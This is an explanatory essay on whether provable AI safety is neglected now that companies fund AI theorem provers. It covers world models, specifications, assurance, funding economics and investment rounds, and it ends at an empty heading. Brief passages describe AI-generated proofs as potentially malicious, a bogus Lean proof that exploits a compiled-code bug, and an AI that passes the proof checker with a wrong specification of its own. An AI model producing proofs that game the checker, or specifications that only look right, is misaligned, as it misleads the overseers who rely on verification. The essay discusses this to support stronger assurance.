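# Is provable AI safety neglected now that companies fund AI theorem proving?

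## What provable AI safety needs besides proofs

Provable AI safety is a branch of AI safety research that aims to support claims about AI systems, and about what those systems build, with machine-checked mathematical proofs. Its tools come from formal verification, the older practice of using such proofs to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack this way, but the effort required deterred most others. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*, an essay on why AI will make verification common.

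Since 2024, investors and large AI laboratories have paid for AI provers, which are AI systems that search for proofs a machine can check. Most of that money has gone to mathematics and software. But a good deal of a safety guarantee does not consist of proof, so people who fund AI safety may not be able to leave formal methods to the market.

### What a checked proof establishes

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a fully precise language. It contains a small program, the proof checker, which accepts or rejects finished proofs. Lean's checker, called the kernel, does nothing else. Errors in an AI prover, or in other automation that helps users find proofs, do no harm because the output still has to pass the checker. As Kleppmann points out, it hardly matters if a language model makes up nonsense, since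 the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes only that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and in the libraries that the file imports. The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended.

The reference manual for Lean also sorts proofs by how much suspicion they deserve, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" class, together with code written to trick the user. For high-risk cases, the manual gives a strict procedure in which a person first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment. A tool named comparator then builds the proof in an isolated sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. This procedure still assumes that the logic is sound, the sandbox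 is secure, the checkers don't share a bug, and the person made no mistake in the statement.

The suspicion has some basis. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows a very short bogus proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The proof exploits a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When the extraction position is extremely distant, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof use results from compiled code if it adds an extra axiom, so the firm could derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's printout of the axioms behind the proof showed the result taken from compiled code. Lean's developers closed the issue within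 five days.

Faults of this kind are fixable, and independent checkers catch some of them. The seL4 kernel's developers did most of their proof in Isabelle. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* sensibly suggests that anyone uneasy about the proof look first at what it assumes about the hardware and the unverified code, because problems are much more likely there.

### World model, specification, verifier

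In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out what a proof about an AI system would have to rest on. Their research programme, guaranteed safe AI, combines three components to obtain quantitative guarantees:

- A world model is an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, with its assumptions stated.
- A specification is the exact statement of what a system must or must not do. A safety specification describes which effects on the world are acceptable.
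- A verifier produces a proof certificate, open to audit, that the AI system satisfies the safety specification relative to the world model.

The qualification "relative to the world model" carries most of the weight. Write W for the world model, P for the system and S for the specification. In the simplest case the verifier establishes that

for every course of events b that W allows while P is running, S holds of b.

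The proof does not cover any course of events that W leaves out. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) defines the verification of ordinary programs in much the same way, as proving a property against a formal model of a program in an execution environment. So ordinary software verification already uses a kind of world model, though a modest one that consists of a processor, some memory, and an operating system. P, as it appears in the proof, is also a mathematical object. The textbook *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) makes this point about chips, where verification relates an abstraction of the chip to an abstraction of the designers' intentions.

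Evidence therefore has to connect the formal objects to the deployed system. Assurance is the evidence and argument that give people other than the builder good reason to rely on a system. A checked proof is one part of it, along with test results, measurements that support the world model, and records showing that the installed program is the one in the proof. People outside the guaranteed safe AI programme divide the work similarly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates research into specifying what a system should do, designing a system that does it, and verifying with high confidence that the system is what its developers claim.

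### A tank that must stay below two metres

Suppose water flows into a tank through a valve, and a controller has to keep the level below 2 m. The controller reads the level once a minute. It orders the valve shut when a reading is 1.8 m or above, and keeps it shut until a reading falls below 1.8 m.

The specification is that the level is below 2 m at all times. In the world model, the gauge is accurate, the tank starts below 1.8 m, and the valve takes a minute to close. Inflow raises the level by at most 0.1 m a minute until the valve has closed, and the level cannot rise afterwards.

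The proof goes by cases on what the controller finds at a reading:

- The reading is below 1.8 m. The level can gain at most 0.1 m before the next reading, so it stays below 1.9 m.
- The reading is 1.8 m or above and the previous one was below 1.8 m. The level is then below 1.9 m, by the case above. The controller orders the valve shut, the level gains at most 0.1 m while the valve closes, and it stays below 2 m.
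- This reading and the previous one are both 1.8 m or above. The valve is already shut, so a level that was below 2 m cannot rise.

Every reading falls under one of these cases and the tank starts in the first, so the level never reaches 2 m. In the worst case, the readings are 1.79 m and then 1.89 m, and the level is 1.99 m when the valve finishes closing. For any threshold T and fastest rise of r per minute, the level can rise by r in the minute before the controller detects that it has reached T, and by another r in the minute the valve takes to close, so the proof requires T + 2r ≤ 2. Here 1.8 + 0.2 is exactly 2, so the design has no slack.

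A proof assistant could check a formal version of this easily. Now leave the proof alone and change other things.

Suppose a storm triples the inflow to 0.3 m a minute. A tank at 1.79 m then reaches 2.09 m by the next reading, exceeding the limit before the controller has acted. The theorem is still true, but it assumes the tank fills at 0.1 m a minute or slower, and that part of the world model was wrong. Redoing the proof for the new rate is trivial, since T + 0.6 ≤ 2 gives a threshold of 1.4 m. But somebody has to supply the 0.3 from rainfall records and knowledge of the drains, and judge whether a worse storm is possible.

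The tank could also run dry, which would burn out a pump that draws on it. The specification sets no lower limit, so an empty tank satisfies it. A controller that shuts the valve on the first day and never opens it again would satisfy it too, and its proof is much shorter. The people who run the pump could have pointed out the missing limit if anyone had asked them.

A technician might instead install an older version of the program, with the threshold at 1.9 m. The final level can then be 2.09 m, after readings of 1.89 m and 1.99 m. The world model is accurate and the specification is what everybody wanted, but the theorem is true of a program that is not on the controller. *Trusting Computations* (2012) lists, among the assumptions formal methods have to make, that the program being run is the one that was verified "and not some variation of it". This is a failure of assurance, and proving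 more about the original program would not reveal it.

The storm and the dry tank are both examples of the world-specification gap, the difference between what the specification and world model describe and what holds in the world. Real projects have this gap too. The seL4 developers write that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, and the developers write that they know it does not. The model omits timing, for instance, so the proof does not rule out an attacker learning a secret from how long an operation takes.

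A kernel is also an easy case because its environment is mostly other computer parts. Critics doubt that anyone can describe messier environments in a fully specified system of symbols (see *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*).

### Verifying with AI and verifying AI

AI for verification means using an AI prover to find proofs about something else, such as a theorem, a compression library, or the tank controller. Verification of AI means proving properties of a neural network itself. Commercial AI provers mainly serve AI for verification.

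An example comes from Lean's chief architect. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct. The product, lean-zip, is verified code, meaning a program delivered with a checked proof that it meets its specification. One of its main theorems states that for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. (Taken alone, that would also hold for two functions that left the data untouched, which is the dry tank again.)

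*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent tried to break lean-zip with more than 105 million automated test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It found a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs depend on. This is a good result for the proofs, but it also shows that they did not cover all the code the program relies on.

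Such work is becoming routine. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the change to the frontier models of late 2025, which crossed a threshold in formal proof. It argues that reviewing and testing specifications now matters more than ever. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can get the specification wrong and still pass the proof checker.

Neural network verification is a separate field from AI theorem proving, with its own competition and its own file formats for networks and specifications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the competition's 2026 round. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer under every sufficiently small change to a picture.

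Language models are much harder, partly because they have so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the task as showing, for a model M and a property R, that R(M(w)) = 1 for every input w in some domain D. If D contains every text of up to n tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) from a vocabulary of size V, it has on the order of Vⁿ members, and a verifier that can only query the model must try them all in the worst case. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of up to ten tokens, that is about 10⁴⁷ queries. The paper's remedy is to restrict D to inputs with enough structure for a finite description.

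Other methods look inside the network, so the query count doesn't apply to them. But according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), they still work only on small models, because proof techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, also points out that a network computes with rounded numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the network that actually runs.

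Proofs about ordinary software can still matter for AI safety if they concern the software around a neural network. For example, a network could control the tank and choose any valve setting, while a small verified program shuts the valve whenever a reading reaches 1.8 m. The proof above still holds, because the case below 1.8 m assumed nothing about what set the valve, so nobody has to understand the network. But the arrangement depends on a short specification and a simple tank, and it protects only against overflow. The same speaker favours using AI to build verified software but denies that this replaces other safety work. The speaker argues that hand-specified programs will not match machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using learned systems, which will still carry risks.

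### What "provable" promises

Within the model, a proof rules out exceptions. The three cases above cover every possible pattern of inflow up to 0.1 m a minute, whereas a year of testing would cover only the inflows of that year.

The record of the seL4 kernel suggests that proving code correct is very valuable. In an account of the seL4 proofs, its developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed the functional correctness proof in 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and deployment. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account, but the difference is hard to explain unless the proofs helped prevent defects.

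A proof guarantees nothing about what lies outside its model. Every verified system has a trusted computing base, which is everything it relies on that hasn't been verified. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, lists the formal model of the processor, the operating system and the tools that check the proofs as typical parts of this base. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) concludes that no proof about a real-world artefact is ever fully complete. Testing is therefore still necessary, and *Computational Logic* (2017) calls the idea that proof removes the need for testing a misconception. The seL4 developers run functional tests even on verified code, partly to check that the specification matches what they intended.

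The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* takes this as an objection to guaranteed safe AI as a whole. He argues that after proving a system safe relative to a world model, someone must still show that the model matches the world, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. He is right that the model must still be checked, but a proof can make the remaining work easier. The seL4 developers note that a complete list of assumptions gives reviewers a few small, specific things to examine instead of many thousands of lines of code. For example, a hydrologist can challenge the assumption that "inflow never exceeds 0.1 m a minute" without reading any code. How much this helps depends on whether the list stays short, and it may not for an AI system acting in a city or a hospital.

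The quantitative guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for also depend on outside knowledge. Suppose that in a given year there is a 0.5% chance that inflow exceeds 0.1 m a minute at some point, and a 0.2% chance that the valve or the gauge fails. If the right program is installed and the rest of the world model holds, an overflow requires at least one of these events, so its probability is at most 0.7% a year. A proof checker can confirm that this bound follows from the two figures, but the 0.5% has to come from rainfall records.

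## What "neglected" means, and the argument that this work is not

Funders who want to do the most good per dollar often ask whether a problem is neglected, meaning that few resources go to it. The question comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grantmaking project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving.

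In May 2014, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* applied the framework to American politics. Importance meant how much humanitarian benefit a policy change would bring, and tractability meant the prospects of achieving it. Crowdedness meant how much existing advocacy pushed for similar goals, and whether it left gaps that a new funder could fill. He wrote that his team understood all three only roughly, a caveat that still matters now that the same ideas are expressed as formulas.

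### The value of an extra dollar

The formulas came from Owen Cotton-Barratt in late 2014. In the version that a careers-advice organisation published, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three factors:

good done / extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Write g for the good done, p for the percentage of the problem that gets solved, i for the percentage by which resources grow, and d for the extra dollars. Scale is g/p, solvability is p/i and neglectedness is i/d, so the formula becomes

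g/d = (g/p) × (p/i) × (i/d).

The p and i on the right cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness is the fraction by which one more dollar increases the total spent on a problem. If R dollars already go to the problem, that fraction is 1/R, so a problem that gets $1 million a year is a hundred times more neglected than one that gets $100 million.

Whether it is also a hundred times better to fund depends on how returns diminish. Let V be the good done by solving the whole problem, and s(R) the fraction of it that R dollars solve. An extra dollar does V × s′(R) of good, where s′(R) is the slope of s at R. The three factors are then

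V × [R × s′(R)] × [1/R].

If s grows with the logarithm of R, the middle factor is a constant k and an extra dollar does Vk/R of good. Increasing R from $1 million to $2 million then solves as much of the problem as increasing it from $100 million to $200 million, for a hundredth of the money. Cotton-Barratt argued that expected benefits should often grow roughly logarithmically for a problem of unknown difficulty, and then considered whole research fields.

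1/R can mislead when returns follow a different curve. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of more work. According to the EA Forum page, leverage also covers problems with constant or increasing returns. Provable safety could plausibly have increasing returns, since a specification is of limited use until somebody can prove something about it.

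*Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours framework gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours themselves caution that neglectedness is a good guide only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. Few institutes work on the causes of ageing, for example, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard, which is a fairly good reason. A bad reason would be that other people don't value the result. On this view, someone who cares about a result ten times as much as the average person should expect about ten times the impact from working on it, judged by their own values.

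### Where the field ends

Whether formal verification looks neglected depends on how narrowly the field is defined. "Formal methods" looks crowded because investors and large laboratories have put a lot of money into AI provers, but "specifications of harm from AI" may look almost empty. Karnofsky noticed the same thing in politics, where an area might have a great deal of academic research but little think-tank work. He also distinguished interest-group funding from philanthropic funding, because philanthropists may have something to offer that interest groups don't.

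80,000 Hours warn that well-chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health, and that a motivated person could change how pressing a problem looks by redefining it. Their safeguard is to assess scale and neglectedness for the same problem.

To illustrate the safeguard with invented figures, suppose $1 billion a year goes to formal methods, of which $5 million goes to specifications of harm from AI. Narrowing the field from the first to the second makes it 200 times more neglected. But if those specifications account for only 1/200 of the good that formal methods could do, scale falls by the same factor, and with equal solvability an extra dollar does as much good as before. The narrow field is a better use of money only if its share of the value is larger than its share of the spending. That is plausibly true for safety, because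 even a very good prover won't stop the water tank's pump from burning out if the specification sets no lower limit.

Commercial provers also may not count as spending on safety at all. 80,000 Hours distinguish direct effort, by people deliberately working on a problem, from indirect effort, by people pursuing something else, such as profit. They usually count only direct effort towards neglectedness and adjust for the rest under solvability. By that convention, a company that builds a prover for mathematicians does not make provable safety any less neglected. It affects solvability instead, which 80,000 Hours expect indirect effort to lower, because other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches. That seems right for someone planning to build another prover, but a good prover may well raise solvability for someone writing specifications, since it makes each specification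 more useful.

### Additionality

Neglectedness describes a field, while the additionality of a particular grant is what it brings about that would not have happened without it. Cotton-Barratt makes this comparison central to estimating the value of work on a problem, which requires estimating what would happen both with and without the extra investment.

How neglected a field is doesn't determine whether a grant is additional. A grant in a crowded field can be fully additional if it pays for a proof that no company wants, while a grant in a nearly empty field can have no additionality if a company was about to publish the same work for free. An additional grant can also be a waste of money, such as one for a machine-checked proof that a chatbot never uses some harmless word, which no firm is likely to pay for.

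80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today. If a charity finishes a prover six months before a company releases a better one, the charity's work has made a prover available only six months sooner.

### The redundancy argument

The argument that commercial spending makes safety-motivated funding of formal methods unnecessary needs four premises:

1. Commercial AI provers will be able to do the proofs that safety needs.
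2. People working on safety will have access to those provers.
3. Somebody will apply the provers to safety problems without safety money.
4. Somebody will also supply the specifications, world models and assurance without safety money, or else safety does not need them.

If all four hold, safety funders can spend their money elsewhere. If only some hold, the argument supports only a narrower conclusion, which depends on which ones hold.

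If the market supplies provers and applies them to safety problems, but supplies nothing else, safety funders should stop paying for proofs and pay for specifications, world models and assurance instead. This conclusion is much weaker than the one the redundancy argument is meant to support, and a funder can accept it without reducing its budget for formal methods.

Suppose instead that anyone can buy an excellent prover, but nobody uses one on safety problems unless paid to. A funder should then pay for researchers and computing time, and still has no reason to build a rival prover. If companies keep their best provers to themselves, the funder should pay for access instead, perhaps by buying a licence or funding an open prover that is somewhat worse. A company might still use its private prover on the software that confines its own models, but outsiders would depend on the company to choose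 what to prove.

If commercial provers turn out to be bad at some kind of proof that safety work requires, there is again a case for funding provers for that kind of proof, but not for the kinds that commercial provers already do well.

The "does not need them" half of the last premise looks weak. In the tank example, the engineers would not have learned of the storm however much they proved. Whether somebody will supply these parts, as the other half claims, depends on who gains from them.

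### What happens when proofs get cheap

Two goods are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. A charity's prover is a substitute for a company's prover, but a specification is mostly a complement to either. The argument that safety-motivated spending is redundant is strongest where that spending buys substitutes for what commercial spending buys.

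Suppose a verified system costs 100 units to produce, and AI then cuts the cost of the proof by 95% but changes nothing else.

| Part | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 70 | 3.5 |
| Specification | 15 | 15 |
| World model | 10 | 10 |
| Assurance | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 33.5 |

The other three parts used to make up 30% of the cost and now make up about 90%. Before the change, a funder who could halve the cost of one part should have chosen proof, which would have saved 35 units per system, compared with 7.5 for specification. Now, halving the cost of proof would save only 1.75 units, while halving the cost of specification would still save 7.5. Even a free prover would save only 3.5.

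The saving on each specification is still 7.5 units, but work on specifications is now more valuable because people can afford more verified systems. A budget of 1,000 units used to buy 10 of them and now buys almost 30. Halving the cost of proof again would raise that to about 31, and halving the cost of specification would raise it to about 38.

The argument so far favours moving safety money from proofs to the other parts, but cheaper proofs also raise the private return on those parts. Suppose a bank would gain 60 units from having its payment software verified. It would not go ahead at a cost of 100 units, but it would at 33.5, of which 30 pay for a specification, a model of the environment and assurance. It would have bought none of these at the higher price. Cheaper proofs have therefore led the bank to fund the parts that commercial money supposedly leaves out, and a grant to this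 bank would now achieve nothing.

This is the best reply in defense of the redundancy argument, and it's a serious one. It works for systems whose owner gains enough to cover the full cost. But the bank will specify what it cares about, presumably that money doesn't vanish from accounts, and nobody should expect that work to produce a specification of harm from AI.

### Why markets underpay for some research

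In economists' standard account, private firms spend too little on research when some of the benefit spills over to other firms. *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) says that these other firms can "free-ride" on the discovery. Such benefits are externalities, which are effects on people who are not party to the decision. In the extreme case the discovery is a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and its producer can't easily keep people from using it.

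Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect too little private research. Research is risky, and insuring against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. It produces information, which is hard to own. And information costs the same to produce however many people use it, so it is used most efficiently when it is free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it.

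His example of the ownership problem is a metal that elaborate tests show is heat-resistant. The tests benefit everyone who later uses the metal for that purpose, any inventor they prompt to test similar metals, and the users of whatever that inventor finds. A patent law that charged all of these people the right amount would have to be unimaginably complex. Selling the information directly is also hard, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay.

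This fits the split between provers and specifications fairly well. A company can keep its prover on its own servers and charge for each proof without giving customers the prover itself. A specification of what a medical AI must never do is useful mainly when doctors, regulators and rival companies can all read it, and anyone who has read it can copy it. If it costs 15 units to write and a hundred hospitals would each gain 1 unit from it, it is worth 100 units in total, but no single hospital will pay for it. The hospitals could split the cost, or each could wait for the others to pay.

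Arrow expects the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose output is useful only as an input to other research. General methods for building world models are probably of this kind. He adds that to the extent that a firm does capture the value of its invention, other people use the invention less than they should. A very profitable prover that few safety researchers can afford would be an example.

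Richard Nelson had made a similar case in his 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. He argued that firms with many different products are the most willing to pay for basic research, since an unexpected result is more likely to be useful somewhere in the business. Arrow makes the related point that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer against risk. Large AI laboratories fit both descriptions quite well. So this theory predicts that they will do less widely beneficial research than would be ideal, not that they will do none.

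In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of what he had written nearly half a century earlier, but he made some corrections. He had assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, and the courts proved him wrong. He had also partly accepted the idea that basic researchers take little interest in applications, until his own research on the transistor changed his mind. A team at Bell Laboratories, a corporate laboratory, had built an amplifier that worked for reasons they had not predicted, and the effort to understand it led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. By 2006 he also thought it too simple to treat universities as a fix for market failure without asking what each kind of institution is good at. For provable safety, that means asking both who will pay for the work and who can do it well.

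Besides spillovers, which are benefits that a firm fails to collect, safety involves harms that the firm doesn't have to bear. Using the same invented costs, suppose that verifying an AI system would bring its owner 20 units and save other people 200 units of expected harm. Society would gain 220 units for a cost of 33.5, but the owner would lose 13.5 and so wouldn't do it. Even a free proof wouldn't change that, because the remaining parts cost 30. A law that made the owner pay for the harm would change the decision, at least up to the point where the damages exceed what the owner could pay.

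A grant would also work. This owner would have needed a subsidy of 80 units to break even when proofs were expensive, and now needs 13.5. The commercial money that made proofs cheap has therefore made safety money go about six times as far here, whereas it made safety money pointless in the bank's case. A funder has to work out which of the two cases it is dealing with.

### Crowding out

Some people reject the case for public funding altogether. In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), Terence Kealey claims that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes him as an impassioned advocate of laissez-faire who has read widely, "if selectively", in the history of science and technology.

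The claim can be partly tested. Public money crowds out private money if firms respond to it by spending less of their own. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of statistical studies and called the findings "ambivalent" overall. The careful studies, about thirty in all, tended to find that public and private spending were complements, but the reviewers warned that this unweighted summary settled nothing. They also described cases in which companies stood to gain so much from a subsidized project that they would probably have paid for it themselves. More recent studies lean further towards finding that subsidies typically stimulate private research.

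One reason for the confusion is that the same cause can increase both kinds of funding. If a technology suddenly looks promising, governments and firms will both spend more on it, even if neither influences the other. Grants and venture capital for AI provers could likewise rise in the same years without one causing the other to rise.

The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a book on government support for computing research, makes the general point that open, exploratory research complements and guides what companies do privately. This supports funding published specifications and methods that commercial provers can use. It's a weaker argument for funding a prover that competes with them.

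None of these findings tests the redundancy argument directly. David and colleagues reviewed how public funding affects private research, and they say they did not examine the reverse effect in any detail. The redundancy argument is about that reverse effect, because it concerns what private spending leaves for other funders to do.

One mechanism they describe does apply here. A tax credit for research can raise what firms spend without producing more research, if what research needs is scarce and just gets more expensive. In formal verification, the scarce input may be people who can turn a vague worry into an exact statement. When a well-funded company hires them to write specifications for its products, universities and charities have to pay more for those who remain. Safety work could then shrink even if nobody cuts its budget. A funder can add to the supply by training more people, but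 bidding for the existing ones will mostly raise their salaries.

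## Who pays for AI provers, and who pays for the rest

### Venture capital

Investors have put $295 million into Harmonic, a Palo Alto company that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, co-founded to build what it calls mathematical superintelligence. Harmonic raised $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026). The last round valued the company at $1.45 billion. Its prover, Aristotle, writes proofs in Lean. The company reports in *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* that Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Math Olympiad with formally verified answers.

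Axiom, which started in March 2025, raised nearly as much in far less time. In October 2025 it announced $64 million at a $300 million valuation, and SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) described the company's goal as an "AI mathematician". Five months later, when Axiom had about 20 employees, Menlo Ventures led a $200 million round that valued it at $1.6 billion. Its founder, Carina Hong, said part of the money would pay for computing and part for hiring, according to Sing Tao Headline's *25歲廣州女學霸輟學創業 聯同數學泰斗創125億獨角獸* (2026).

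The next largest sum was the $70 million that &Truth, a public benefit corporation, raised in October 2026 to check code in many programming languages. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that the company credited "AI-safety and venture-capital leaders" but named none of them.

Other rounds were much smaller. Khosla Ventures led a $6 million seed round for Theorem, which verifies AI-written software, and VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* lists SAIF and Halcyon, two investors interested in AI safety, among the participants. Midas raised $10 million for a verification platform, according to Pulse 2.0's *Midas*. Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million in November 2026. Metaplanet, which belongs to Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, co-led the round, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead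 investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*. VCBacked's *Math*, a startup database entry, gives a figure of $15 million for Math, Inc., which deserves little weight. Logical Intelligence and Logos Research also have investors, but the sums are unclear.

Two companies have raised money mainly for the parts a proof depends on. Pramaana Labs (2026) announced $27 million to write the US tax code, clinical protocols and financial regulations in a formal language, which is specification work. Lanyon AI (2026) announced $10.6 million for an AI that produces simulations of physical systems for aerospace and nuclear engineering, with proofs that the code matches its specification. These simulations are similar to world models, but the proofs don't show that the physics in them is right.

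### What the laboratories spend

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for proving. They may well spend more than all of these startups together, but outsiders can't tell, because a laboratory's prover is often just its general-purpose model. For example, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic also sells Claude for everyday tasks such as writing emails. The AI behind lean-zip, the verified compression library, was a general-purpose model too.

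Suppose a laboratory spends $500 million on training a model and devotes 2% of the computing to Lean problems. An accountant could charge $10 million of this to proving. The charge could also be lower, because practice in Lean probably improved the model's other reasoning, or higher, because the model couldn't have learned to prove much without the other 98%. Almost any figure up to $500 million is defensible. Specialised systems are only a little easier to cost. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, but a version of the company's general-purpose Gemini model translated the problems it trained on.

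Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods for AI safety, had the impression in early 2025 that laboratories ran proof projects for fun, to show off or to improve their products, without any particular vision. That was probably fair when most of these projects were about competition mathematics. The description fits Anthropic's work on libraries less well, because the company presents that work as a defence against AI systems that find and exploit bugs.

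### Public and philanthropic money

The largest public sum for provable safety comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. This included £18 million for specialised AI provers, funding that ARIA later cancelled. Most of the £59 million is for specifications, world models and assurance. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is building an open-source assurance toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to model and verify critical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* names secure software and hardware and critical infrastructure as the targets.

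Other grants pay for the same work as venture capitalists do, which is AI that proves mathematics. The AI for Math Fund is an $18 million programme, and EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) describes one of its grants, for open-source tools that translate whole mathematical papers into Lean. This is autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into formal statements. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called expMath, which Math, Inc. thanks in *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). That paper reports a machine-written formalization of about 200,000 lines. Neither programme is presented as AI safety work. If they were, the redundancy argument would apply to them quite well, because investors already fund the same work.

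The Beneficial AI Foundation is harder to classify. It has close ties to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that has received money from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum. The foundation asked people who write proofs for a living what slows them down, and in autumn 2025 it launched VeriLib, a platform for verified software. This work mostly helps people produce verified code.

Dougherty thought in early 2025 that ARIA and this circle were almost the only funders interested in guaranteed safe AI, and that the reception elsewhere was unenthusiastic. He wrote that Coefficient Giving was not interested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, was not taking part either, even though some people who wrote the field's position papers helped with its grant decisions.

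He was answering Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and asked how a field with so little money could be overrated. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he had meant the claims of its proponents, which often seemed unrealistic to him. He had no strong opinion on overall funding levels, though he generally favoured projects that extend existing practice over attempts to build a new paradigm.

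Some funders have become more active since then, mostly as investors. Tallinn now has a stake in Sequent through Metaplanet. SAIF and Halcyon have stakes in Theorem, and the unnamed backers of &Truth apparently include people from AI safety. ARIA opened a new funding call in 2026 for work on hardening software against cyberattacks. Smaller-scale support includes a fellowship with 14 mentors, which advertised in May 2026 for people to work on eliciting and validating specifications, among other things. There is no comparable sign of change at Coefficient Giving or in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own grants, so Dougherty's description may still hold for them.

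An investment can achieve less than a grant of the same size, because another investor might have made it instead. Khosla Ventures led Theorem's round, and Theorem would probably have found another investor for the share that SAIF and Halcyon took.

### The sums side by side

| Recipient or programme | Sum | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295 million (September 2024 to November 2025) | Proving |
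| Axiom | $264 million (October 2025 and March 2026) | Proving |
| &Truth | $70 million (October 2026) | Proving |
| Math, Inc. | $15 million (March 2026, unconfirmed) | Proving and autoformalization |
| Midas | $10 million | Proving |
| Theorem | $6 million | Proving |
| Sequent | $2.2 million (November 2026) | Proving |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million (June 2026) | Specification |
| Lanyon AI | $10.6 million (August 2026) | Modelling, and proofs about code |
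| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Modelling, specification and assurance, apart from the cancelled provers |
| AI for Math Fund | $18 million | Proving and autoformalization, for mathematics |

The companies' funding rounds add up to about $700 million. Harmonic and Axiom raised 80% of that, while the two companies that mainly work on specification or modelling raised about 5%.

These sums are not directly comparable. A grant pays for specific work, whereas a company can save the money from a funding round for years or spend it on a sales team. The valuations are not spending. Some money also belongs in more than one row of the table, because a company that sells proofs has to help its customers write specifications. Math, Inc. intends its software to "infer the spec" from whatever material a customer supplies, according to Hack VC's *Why we invested in Math Inc*. The table also omits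 the laboratories' spending, so the true total for proving is higher, perhaps much higher.

The 5% is still low compared with the last section's invented costs, where the parts other than proof made up about 90% of the total once proofs got cheap. The gap may look larger than it is because customers pay for some of this work themselves. The bank in that example would specify its payment software out of its own budget, which wouldn't appear in any list of funding rounds. ARIA's programme is worth very roughly $80 million, about twice what Pramaana Labs and Lanyon AI have raised between them, so a large part of the known money for these parts depends on one public agency.

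### What the companies say they will sell

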